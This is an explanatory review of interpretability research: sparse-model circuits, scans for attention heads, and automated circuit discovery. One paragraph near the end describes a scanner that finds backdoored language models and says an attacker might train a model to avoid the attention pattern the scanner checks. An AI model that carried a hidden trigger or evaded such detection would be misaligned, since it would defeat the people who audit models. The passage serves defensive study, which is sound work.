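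Each node gets a switch. When the switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. The researchers then train the switches to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes left on and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so they substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. They usually look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Their main measure of interpretability is the number of edges in these circuits, averaged over the tasks.

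### Closing a string

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening token is either `("` or `('`, and the closing token is `")` or `')`. The circuit works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the embedding of the opening token. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote-type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
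2. A head in a later attention layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to wherever the detector is active.
3. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

If the opening quote gets an attention score of 5 and each of 20 other tokens gets 0, the quote receives 88% of the attention. If the classifier is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88.

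The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. These totals work out if each neuron reads both embedding channels:

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading into them |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding channels that the MLP reads | 2 | 0 |
| MLP neurons | 2 | 4 |
| Channels that the MLP writes | 2 | 2 |
| The same channels, as the attention layer reads them | 2 | 0 |
| Query, key and value channels | 3 | 2 |
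| Channel that the head writes | 1 | 1 |

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, the researchers fixed every node outside it at its average value, and the circuit still did the task almost perfectly. To test necessity, they removed only the few nodes in the circuit for each of their tasks, which severely damaged performance. On ordinary training data, holding the constant query fixed raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

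The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them. The others may serve other behaviours. But the node that the head writes to seems to have the same meaning throughout the training data. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example because it is so clean.

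### A prediction from a messier circuit

They also interpreted two other circuits by hand, and each of the three took about a day's work. One of the two tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. An early head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type, and a later head finds that token by matching the name. Induction heads use the same arrangement.

The other circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. If this is right, the model should mistakenly close a long nested list with one bracket. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10.

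The full sparse model failed on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in a comment could make it close a flat list twice. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they average too, though they could have failed for other reasons.

### How circuit size compares

At the same loss on the training data, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Part of this gap arises because nearly every possible connection between the nodes that pruning keeps counts as an edge in a dense model, so the same number of nodes produces more edges.

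If the total number of parameters stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model improves this trade-off. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, a wider model has smaller circuits and predicts better. Training for longer generally lowers the loss too, but it makes circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues couldn't keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest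 of the chip. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable dense ones.

### Doubts about the pruned circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The main result therefore mostly holds up, and isn't only a product of counting edges.

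But he also found that pruning can produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do. He invented a task in which "is" should follow a sentence about a male name and "when" should follow one about a female name. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right word more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

In another circuit, one head attends to the name in the full model, but after pruning it spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. The same shortcut is possible in the string example. With even attention over 21 tokens, the output would still have the right sign, but its size would be only about 0.05.

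Drori's most worrying result concerns prompts with two names, where the model has to choose the pronoun that fits the first. The names in his pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name also works. The full model can't rely on that shortcut, because it gave the right pronoun 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

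Drori replaced pruned nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. He chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. His results therefore don't refute the string circuit, which Gao and colleagues also checked by hand, but they show that a smaller circuit with the same task loss isn't necessarily a better explanation. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

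In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning. They removed one MLP weight at a time, asked a language model to write a short rule for when the removal matters, and tested the rule on new text. In Drori's sparse model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. The figure for one of Gao and colleagues' models was 15%. Sparse training seems to make weights easier to explain, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable rule of this kind. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and leave what it computes unexplained.

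### Bridges to a dense model

Since sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues want to use them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge between the two before each attention layer and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

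Two training losses keep the models aligned. One penalises errors in the translated activations. The other penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid of the two models, which might, for example, run the dense model up to some layer and the sparse model from there on. The researchers trained only on hybrids that switch once, because the number of combinations doubles with every layer.

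To carry a change across, they choose one readable channel in the sparse model. Let $c$ be its value on the current prompt and $c'$ its value on a prompt with the other answer. They then add

$$\Delta h = s\,(c' - c)\,r$$

to the dense model's activation at each token, where $r$ is the bridge's direction for that channel, after a correction for scale, and $s$ sets the strength from 0 to 1. If the channel is +1 at an opening double quote and would be −1 at a single one, the full change at that token is $-2r$.

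They tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model, using a separate four-layer sparse model for each:

| Task | Channel they changed | Effect on the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | Whether the opening quote is single or double | Probability of a single quote rose steeply |
| Colon after `while True`, new line after `return True` | Whether the line began with `if`, `while` or `except` | Probability of a colon rose, but less steeply |

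These results are causal evidence that the dense model uses information about quote type, and to some extent about how the line began, and that the bridge can be used to locate this information. But the researchers report results for only two channels, which they picked by hand, and they call the work preliminary.

### The same mechanism or a translatable one

Bridges align the two models only between layers, so they don't show how the dense model computes within a layer. The sparse model finds the opening quote with one head, but a dense model could use several overlapping heads and still store the result along a single direction. Changing the value along that direction would change the dense model's answer whether one head or several had computed it.

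Training could also produce agreement that wouldn't otherwise exist, because it pushes the sparse model to work with the dense model's activations. This helps in building a replacement, but makes the bridge weaker evidence that sparse and dense models naturally learn the same circuits. Gao and colleagues also found that the two kinds of model do poorly on the same tokens about as consistently as two dense models with different random seeds, but this shows only that they behave similarly.

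In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits in dense models with circuits in models where 75% of the weights were zero, without using bridges. Both kinds of model had learned to predict steps in simple logical proofs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their most important groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random selection. The overlap between attention heads looked much higher, at 0.666, but many heads had tied scores and the analysis always broke ties in the same order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028.

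The models may use the same algorithm despite the low overlap. In one pair of examples, both followed the same broad path from reading the premises to writing the answer, but through different components, which would fit the weak form of universality. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap between connections was also above chance.

Starting from a dense model doesn't guarantee the same circuit either. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes making the attention in a trained GPT-2 sparse. The new attention patterns matched the original ones better than chance, but the match was limited, and some of the computation had moved into new pathways.

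The relationship is easier to study in the other direction, by starting with a readable model and compressing it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once. The model is sparse in its activations, while its weights are dense. When they trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate one of these layers, each neuron in the dense MLP mixed together about 150 of the original neurons. Because researchers know which neurons the dense MLP was trained to reproduce, they could use such a pair to test whether a bridge recovers them.

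Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix $W$ as the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$, instead of using a second model. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others, so researchers can remove units individually to find a circuit. The method worked on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, after adjusting the nonzero values to stop errors from building up. The method keeps the analysis much closer to the dense model's weights, but a matrix can be factored in many ways, and a close approximation doesn't show that the model's computation divides into those particular units.

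## Scanning many models for known attention heads

Researchers have to train a new bridge for every dense model they want to study, but testing for a known attention pattern takes much less work. Once they know where an induction head should attend, a short script can score every head in any open model. Nanda used the same code to map the induction heads of 40 models. A high score is harder to interpret, because the scan only measures where a head attends, and heads with other mechanisms may attend to the same places.

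### Selectivity and false positives

The prefix-matching score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the expected token. How much a given share means depends on the length of the text. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives 10% to each of ten tokens, but only 0.1% to each of 1,000. Selectivity corrects for this by dividing by a uniform baseline. For a text of $T$ tokens with $k$ target positions, Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines it as

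$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

With 256 tokens and one target, attention of 0.4 gives 0.4 × 255 = 102×. Xu's usual threshold for an induction head is 50×, which corresponds to attention of about 0.2. A head can therefore qualify while about four-fifths of its attention goes to other tokens.

The highest possible selectivity under this formula is 255×, but Xu reports values up to nearly 100 million. Xu probably divided by the average attention that the other positions actually received. An attention of 0.4 would then score 170×, 0.95 about 5,000× and 0.991 about 28,000×. Dividing this way makes little difference near the threshold, but small differences in attention can produce huge differences between top scores.

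A scan also needs a very low false-positive rate, because real cases are rare. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, as Pythia 6.9B does, and that five of them are induction heads. A test that wrongly flags 1% of the other heads produces about ten false hits. Even if it finds all five induction heads, only about a third of the heads it flags are induction heads. Screening for six patterns at the same false-positive rate would produce about 60 false hits.

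A second test helps if its errors differ from the first test's. If it also wrongly flags 1% of heads, independently of the first test, the expected number of false hits falls from ten to 0.1. If the same property causes false hits on both tests, all ten could remain. This is a good reason to combine prefix matching, which measures where a head attends, with a copying score, which measures what it writes.

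### Xu's three steps

Xu's single-author preprint from May 2026 combines a selectivity screen with a ranking and an ablation. Xu developed the recipe partly on six copies of a 51-million-parameter model, each trained from a different seed, and applied it to models as large as OLMoE. That model has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for any one token, because it is a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks. The steps are:

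1. Rank the heads by how varied their outputs are. Collect a head's output at the last token of many prompts, and measure how many directions these outputs span. Add up this measure over the course of training.
2. Screen for attention patterns. Calculate each head's selectivity for six targets: the token that induction would copy, the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token, the current token itself, and the few tokens before it. A head needs at least 30× for a label, 50× to count as part of the induction circuit and 100× for the previous-token circuit.
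3. Remove the selected heads together. Compare the damage with that from removing equally many random heads in the same layers, and from removing every head in those layers.

The measure in the first step is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the table of outputs, which record how much the outputs vary along each of its main directions. PR is 1 if the output always points the same way and 4 if it is spread equally over four directions. A 90/10 split between two directions gives 1.38. A head that always attends to an attention sink scores close to 1, while a head that fetches a different word from each prompt scores much higher. The ranking requires no labels, but it also can't show what kind of information a head fetches.

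In the small models, the ranking worked well on at least one seed. Xu trained them on children's stories mixed with prompts in which the model has to recall a secret code word given earlier. As one model learned this task, the outputs of four first-layer heads went from spanning about two directions to more than 20. Removing all four heads cut the model's accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other first-layer heads left it at 85%. Removing only the most important of the four cut it to 60%.

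In a model trained with a different seed, the ranking selected four heads in the last two layers. Removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. But removing the four first-layer heads with the same numbers as in the first model cut it to 25%. Xu concludes that both models use these first-layer heads. But head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for them to match across seeds. Xu also doesn't report the effect of removing four other first-layer heads from the second model. Either the ranking left out heads that matter, or removing any four first-layer heads lowers accuracy by a similar amount.

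### Induction heads in larger models

For models trained on ordinary text, Xu used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing "A B" and ending with a second "A". The table shows how often each model's top prediction was "B".

| Model | Heads removed | Before | After | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% | Not reported |
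| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Removing a handful of heads nearly abolished induction in every model, but the larger models rarely succeeded even with all their heads intact. OLMo gave 20 correct answers (1.00%) before the removal and one after. In OLMoE, removing random heads did nearly three-quarters as much damage as removing the selected ones.

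Each comparison also relies on a single random draw, which can be misleading. When Xu removed a larger random set from Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. Eight further draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, and Xu couldn't find the reason. Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

A test on web text gives better evidence for OLMoE. At positions where the next token had already appeared in the text, removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

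Removing the previous-token heads also almost eliminated induction in the last three models, as the two-head mechanism predicts. However, Xu lists the same control figures for this test as for the induction heads, even though the two sets of heads differ in size and are mostly in different layers. The previous-token test therefore seems to lack its own control.

### Heads that the scan missed

In Pythia 410M, removing the six top-ranked heads only reduced induction accuracy from 3.7% to 2.1%. When Xu instead screened all 384 heads, 11 had an induction selectivity of at least 50×, and removing them reduced accuracy to zero. Only three of these 11 were among the 30 top-ranked heads. In models where most heads are attention sinks, the top-ranked heads are mostly general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so Xu screens every head rather than only the top-ranked ones.

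Giving each head a single label also hides the other roles some heads play. One head in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287× for the first token and 124× for induction. Its strongest pattern would label it an attention sink, but removing it alone cut induction accuracy by half.

The 50× threshold came from Pythia 410M and fits some other models better than others. In Pythia 1B it finds three heads, but removing the six heads above 30× does more damage. Accuracy falls to zero only when all 11 heads above 10× are removed. In OLMo, two heads above 100× account for nearly the whole effect. Xu suggests a threshold of 2× for a first pass, which leaves 21–38% of heads to examine, and 50× for claims about which heads belong to a circuit.

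Xu also reports that 17–19% of heads have an identifiable specialised function in three models with between 124 and 410 million parameters. These figures agree mostly because Xu labelled only the 30 top-ranked heads out of 144, or the top 80 out of 384, so the share could not exceed 20.8% in any model. Under a different criterion, which counts heads whose induction selectivity exceeds 99% of the scores for random target positions, the share was about 18% in Pythia 160M and 410M but ranged from 4.7% to 27.3% in the three larger models.

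### When the pattern doesn't cause the behaviour

The following month, a second preprint, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), tested whether heads with the expected attention patterns contribute to a task. Xu started with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, looked for four of the circuit's head types in three other models, and removed each group in turn. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

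| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models contain heads with the expected patterns, but a different group matters most in each. Pythia 1B's strongest name mover attends about 20 times as much to the right name as to the repeated one. Yet removing the top five name movers improved accuracy by 7 points. This may be chance, since removing random sets of heads from the same layers changed accuracy by +2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0 across ten sets. Xu suggests that earlier layers have already computed the answer and that the name movers' attention merely reflects it.

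That explanation is probably too simple. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowered Pythia's performance by 33 points, but removing them together with the name movers lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. The name movers may therefore serve as a backup, as some heads in GPT-2 Small do.

Removing Pythia's previous-token heads did not affect accuracy on a task about choosing a later year, so the heads' large effect isn't just general damage. However, Xu gives results from ten random draws only for the task-specific patterns, not for previous-token heads.

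Some heads with the expected pattern harm performance. One task uses prompts like "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". In Pythia 1B, removing the five heads that best matched the pattern for this task raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them also helped. These heads attended only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much to the right city as to the wrong one. Selectivity compared attention to the right city with attention to an average token, so a head could score high without distinguishing well between the two cities.

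Four of the five heads were mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded sinks, the next five heads did contribute to the task, and removing them lowered performance by 16 points. But excluding sinks did not work in OLMo, where 78% of heads count as sinks and several of them help with the task. Xu therefore recommends removing each head individually, but this underestimates the importance of heads that can replace one another. In the 51-million-parameter model, removing the four important heads one at a time lowered performance by a total of 37 points, while removing them together lowered it by 69.

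The measured effect of removing heads also depends on the metric. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left accuracy on indirect object identification almost unchanged but cut the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95.

Xu reports that, across four tasks and three models, no two of the twelve combinations shared the same most important group of heads with a similar effect. This is slightly overstated, because previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE on the task about cities, with losses of 32 and 38 points. They also mattered most in OLMoE on two other tasks, though by only about one point on one of them. Xu proposes that MoE models generally build more complex behaviours on previous-token heads, but OLMoE is the only MoE model in the study.

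Xu's results show that a researcher can use GPT-2's circuit as a list of head types to look for in another model, but still has to test which of them the task depends on in that model.

### Scans for other kinds of head

Attention patterns show where a head looks, and for some heads the more distinctive part is what they write. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They passed each token through the embedding, the first MLP layer, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding:

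$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

A head passes for "Monday" if this product gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other weekday. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, which include numbers, days, months and letters.

Random outputs would pass for about one token per sequence, or 3% of the total, so noise alone is very unlikely to produce a false positive. But the numbers from 1 to 200 make up about two-thirds of the basic list, so a head that could increment only numbers might still qualify.

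Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. They studied the strongest one in Pythia 1.4B more closely and found that its inputs contain features for the last digit of a number. One of these features is active for "2", "32", "February" and "second". A probe trained only on numerals recovered the correct digit for 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences. This is consistent with the waves with a period of ten that other researchers found in language models doing arithmetic.

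They also tried editing these features. When they removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head produced "eighth", as expected. For numbers from 20 to 29, such edits worked in 89% of cases when the new digit was at least as large as the old one. The edits mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head also favours later items over earlier ones, which the digit features don't explain. The edits didn't work at all for days or letters.

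The label "successor head" is also incomplete. In 128 passages of ordinary text, incrementing accounted for only about 38% of the reduction in loss that Gould and colleagues attributed to the head. The head also completes acronyms, for example by predicting "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (". A scan for succession would find this head but would not show that it completes acronyms.

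Xu also looked for successor heads by checking whether a head attends to the current item. The best match in Pythia 1B instead put 91% of its attention on the previous token. In OLMo, all five candidates were in the first layer. Removing them lowered the score by 81 points, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 on average. Xu never tested whether the candidates increment anything, so we can learn little from these results about the heads that Gould and colleagues described.

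*Copy Suppression* studies one of GPT-2 Small's negative name mover heads on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict that "All's fair in love and" will continue with "love", the head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

Both halves of this behaviour are visible in the weights. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. With about 50,000 tokens, chance would produce this for 0.02% of them. To test the QK circuit, the researchers used the vector that represents a prediction of a token as the query. For 96% of tokens, the best-matching key came from the same token. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

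*Copy Suppression* also applies this explanation to the heads with negative copying scores that Olsson and colleagues had noticed.

Wu and colleagues introduced retrieval heads in 2024 by hiding a short statement in a long text and asking the model to repeat it. A head gets credit whenever the token it attends to most lies in the hidden statement and is also the token the model produces. They found a small share of such heads in every model they examined. A head can attend to the right word while another head does the copying, so the score alone doesn't show that a head contributes to retrieval. The evidence for that comes from ablation, since models often failed to retrieve the statement when these heads were disabled.

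### Reading the weights without running the model

Gould and colleagues' scan needs no text because it works on the weights. MAPS, which Elhelo and Geva proposed in 2024, extends this idea to many kinds of relation. It converts a head's OV circuit into a table that maps input tokens to output tokens. To test for a relation such as country to capital, it checks how often the correct output ranks near the top for its input. Researchers can also look at the strongest entries in the table to find relations they hadn't thought to test.

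Such a table shows what a head would write if it attended to a given token, but not whether it ever attends there. It also assumes that the head's input is close to the token's own embedding, but in later layers, earlier heads may have added information from elsewhere in the text. An induction head's OV circuit looks much like that of any other copying head, so telling them apart requires the QK circuit.

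Composition scores, which Elhage and colleagues used to link previous-token heads to induction heads, also come from the weights alone. Nanda's informal impression was that the scores don't work well on the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. One possible reason is that they compare the overall size of weight matrices. If two heads communicate through only one or two of the many directions they can use, the connection will barely affect that overall size.

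A different approach is to train the detector. Programmers can write small algorithms in a language called RASP, and a compiler called Tracr turns them into transformer weights. This can produce any number of networks with known programs, so Langosco and colleagues in 2023, and Thurnherr and Riesen in 2024, used such networks to train a detector that reads the weights and outputs the program. This works to a useful extent on new compiled networks. But compiled weights are unusually tidy, with each variable in its own part of the residual stream. A detector could rely on that tidiness, so success on compiled networks is weak evidence that it would work on trained ones, where features overlap.

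Scans can also look for mechanisms planted on purpose. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. In early 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for such models that doesn't need to be given the trigger in advance. It gets the model to output fragments of the text used to plant the backdoor, then checks whether any of them act as a trigger. One sign it uses is that a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another rather than to the rest of the prompt. Researchers can plant backdoors themselves, so they can measure how many the scanner misses, which is rarely possible for mechanisms that arise in training. The base-rate problem remains. If one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about ten clean models for every backdoored one. An attacker who knows which attention pattern the scanner looks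 for may also be able to train a model to avoid it.

### What counts as the same mechanism

When a scan flags heads in two models, it may still be unclear in what sense they are the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which they can correspond:

| Axis | What the two heads have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
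| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry |

Trott considers only the functional axis necessary. Olsson and colleagues described two kinds of induction head. Both have the same function, but they differ on the relational axis because only one depends on a previous-token head.

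To compare two of these axes, Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the previous token, on average, in ten English stories. The models were Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size and 16 snapshots from each training run.

The strongest previous-token head emerged at about the same point in all four model sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every model and seed explained 95% of the variance. Larger models started slightly earlier, improved faster and reached higher peaks.

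The layer in which these heads appeared varied much more. Even among the 14-million-parameter models, which differed only in their seed, the strongest heads were sometimes in one layer and sometimes in the next. Across sizes, the heads were somewhat more common in the middle layers, but their position was not reliable. This matches Xu's scan, where the strongest previous-token heads in Pythia 160M and 410M were in layers 3 and 5, although the larger model has twice as many layers. A researcher who finds a head in one model should therefore search every layer when looking for it in another.

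The shared timing may arise partly because all the Pythia models were trained on the same data with similar procedures. Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.95 between the training curves of models of different sizes, but any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott acknowledges that the study measured only attention, so it doesn't establish that the heads do the same job in every model.

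In 2024, Tigges and colleagues examined whole circuits, also in Pythia models. They found that the abilities they studied and the types of head behind them emerged after similar amounts of training data in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. This supports the weak form of universality.

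Heads can also stay in place when the training data changes moderately. Xu compared a 124-million-parameter model before and after further training on a different collection of English web text. The same five heads exceeded the 50× threshold for induction at both points. The second phase was short and the two collections are similar, so this doesn't show that the circuit would survive a switch to, say, computer code.

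### Differences in attention design

Most of these comparisons involve models with standard attention, where each head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in far fewer heads. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, removing heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%.

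| Task | Heads removed in Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Heads removed in Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | more than 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that all three models know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The two counts measure different things. In Qwen2.5, six or seven query heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one shared set can disable all of them. Six removals could affect around 40 query heads, more than the 28 that Pythia 6.9B needed for induction. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two model families differ in their training data, tokenisers and training procedures.

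The single head that matters in the two larger Qwen models may not belong to a specific circuit. For both indirect object identification and factual recall, it is in the first layer, where damage can disrupt everything that follows. Venkatesh's control for indirect object identification can't rule this out because it removed a random head from a middle layer. The control should come from the same layer, since OLMo lost most of its ability to continue sequences when Xu removed five random first-layer heads.

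The two researchers also reach different conclusions about Pythia's induction heads. Xu nearly eliminated induction in Pythia 1B by removing three heads, while Venkatesh needed 22 in the slightly larger Pythia 1.4B. In Pythia 160M, Xu found two heads whose removal reduced accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%, but Venkatesh found no working induction circuit. But Xu measured how often the right token was the model's top prediction, which was so rare that a small disturbance could eliminate it, while Venkatesh measured the loss, which also reflects smaller changes in probability. To compare circuit sizes across architectures, researchers would need to use the same measure in both, and preferably train two models that differ only in their attention design.

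## How far an extracted circuit can be trusted

A scan finds only patterns researchers already know to look for. Without a known pattern, they can use an algorithm to search a network's connections for a small subset that does the task by itself. Several 2026 papers report that one network can contain many such subsets for the same task, but the papers disagree about what this means.

### Searching for circuits automatically

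Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments that Wang and colleagues had done by hand to find the indirect-object circuit. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. The researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, matching corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

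1. Take an edge that leads into the current node, and replace what passes along it with the value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further this moves the network's predictions from those of the full model.
3. If the change is smaller than $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Once every edge into the node has had its turn, move to the next node back.

In symbols, ACDC deletes an edge when

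$$D(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current circuit, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same circuit without the edge. $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. Because each test compares the new circuit with the current one, small losses can add up. A hundred deletions that each cost 0.009 would all pass a threshold of 0.01, and together they would cost 0.9.

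Every test requires another run of the model. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients to estimate all the effects at once. If $e$ is the value that passes along an edge and $L$ is the score on the task, then

$$L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{clean}} \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^T\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, computed this for every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, then kept the edges with the largest scores. They couldn't use KL divergence as the metric because the unmodified model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the gradient there is zero for every edge.

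Attribution patching estimates effects by assuming that the score changes linearly with each activation. Suppose the score depends on an activation $a$ as $4a - a^2$, and patching moves $a$ from 0 to 2. The slope at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 8, but the true change is 4. Syed and colleagues saw errors of about this size in a small model that completes docstrings, where the estimates were typically about twice the true effects and explained only 27% of their variance. Even so, attribution patching matched the human-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest using it to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

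*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimate by adding a term for curvature. In this example the term is −4, which makes the estimate exact. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. When they corrected only for the curvature of the component itself, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction. Their method takes about three times as long as a single backward pass, so they recommend using it only where the curvature term is large compared with the original estimate.

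### Tests against known answers

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC against circuits researchers had found by hand. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a method that perfectly separates circuit edges from other edges and about 0.5 for guessing. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small has to finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted values | Task score, corrupted values | KL divergence, zeros |
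|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

With the settings in the first column, ACDC beat both of the older methods Conmy and colleagues tested on all three tasks. But on two tasks its score fell sharply when they changed what the algorithm measured or what it put in place of a deleted edge. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers. Conmy and colleagues point out that the human-made circuits used as answer keys, such as the 1,041-edge circuit for indirect object identification, probably include some unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

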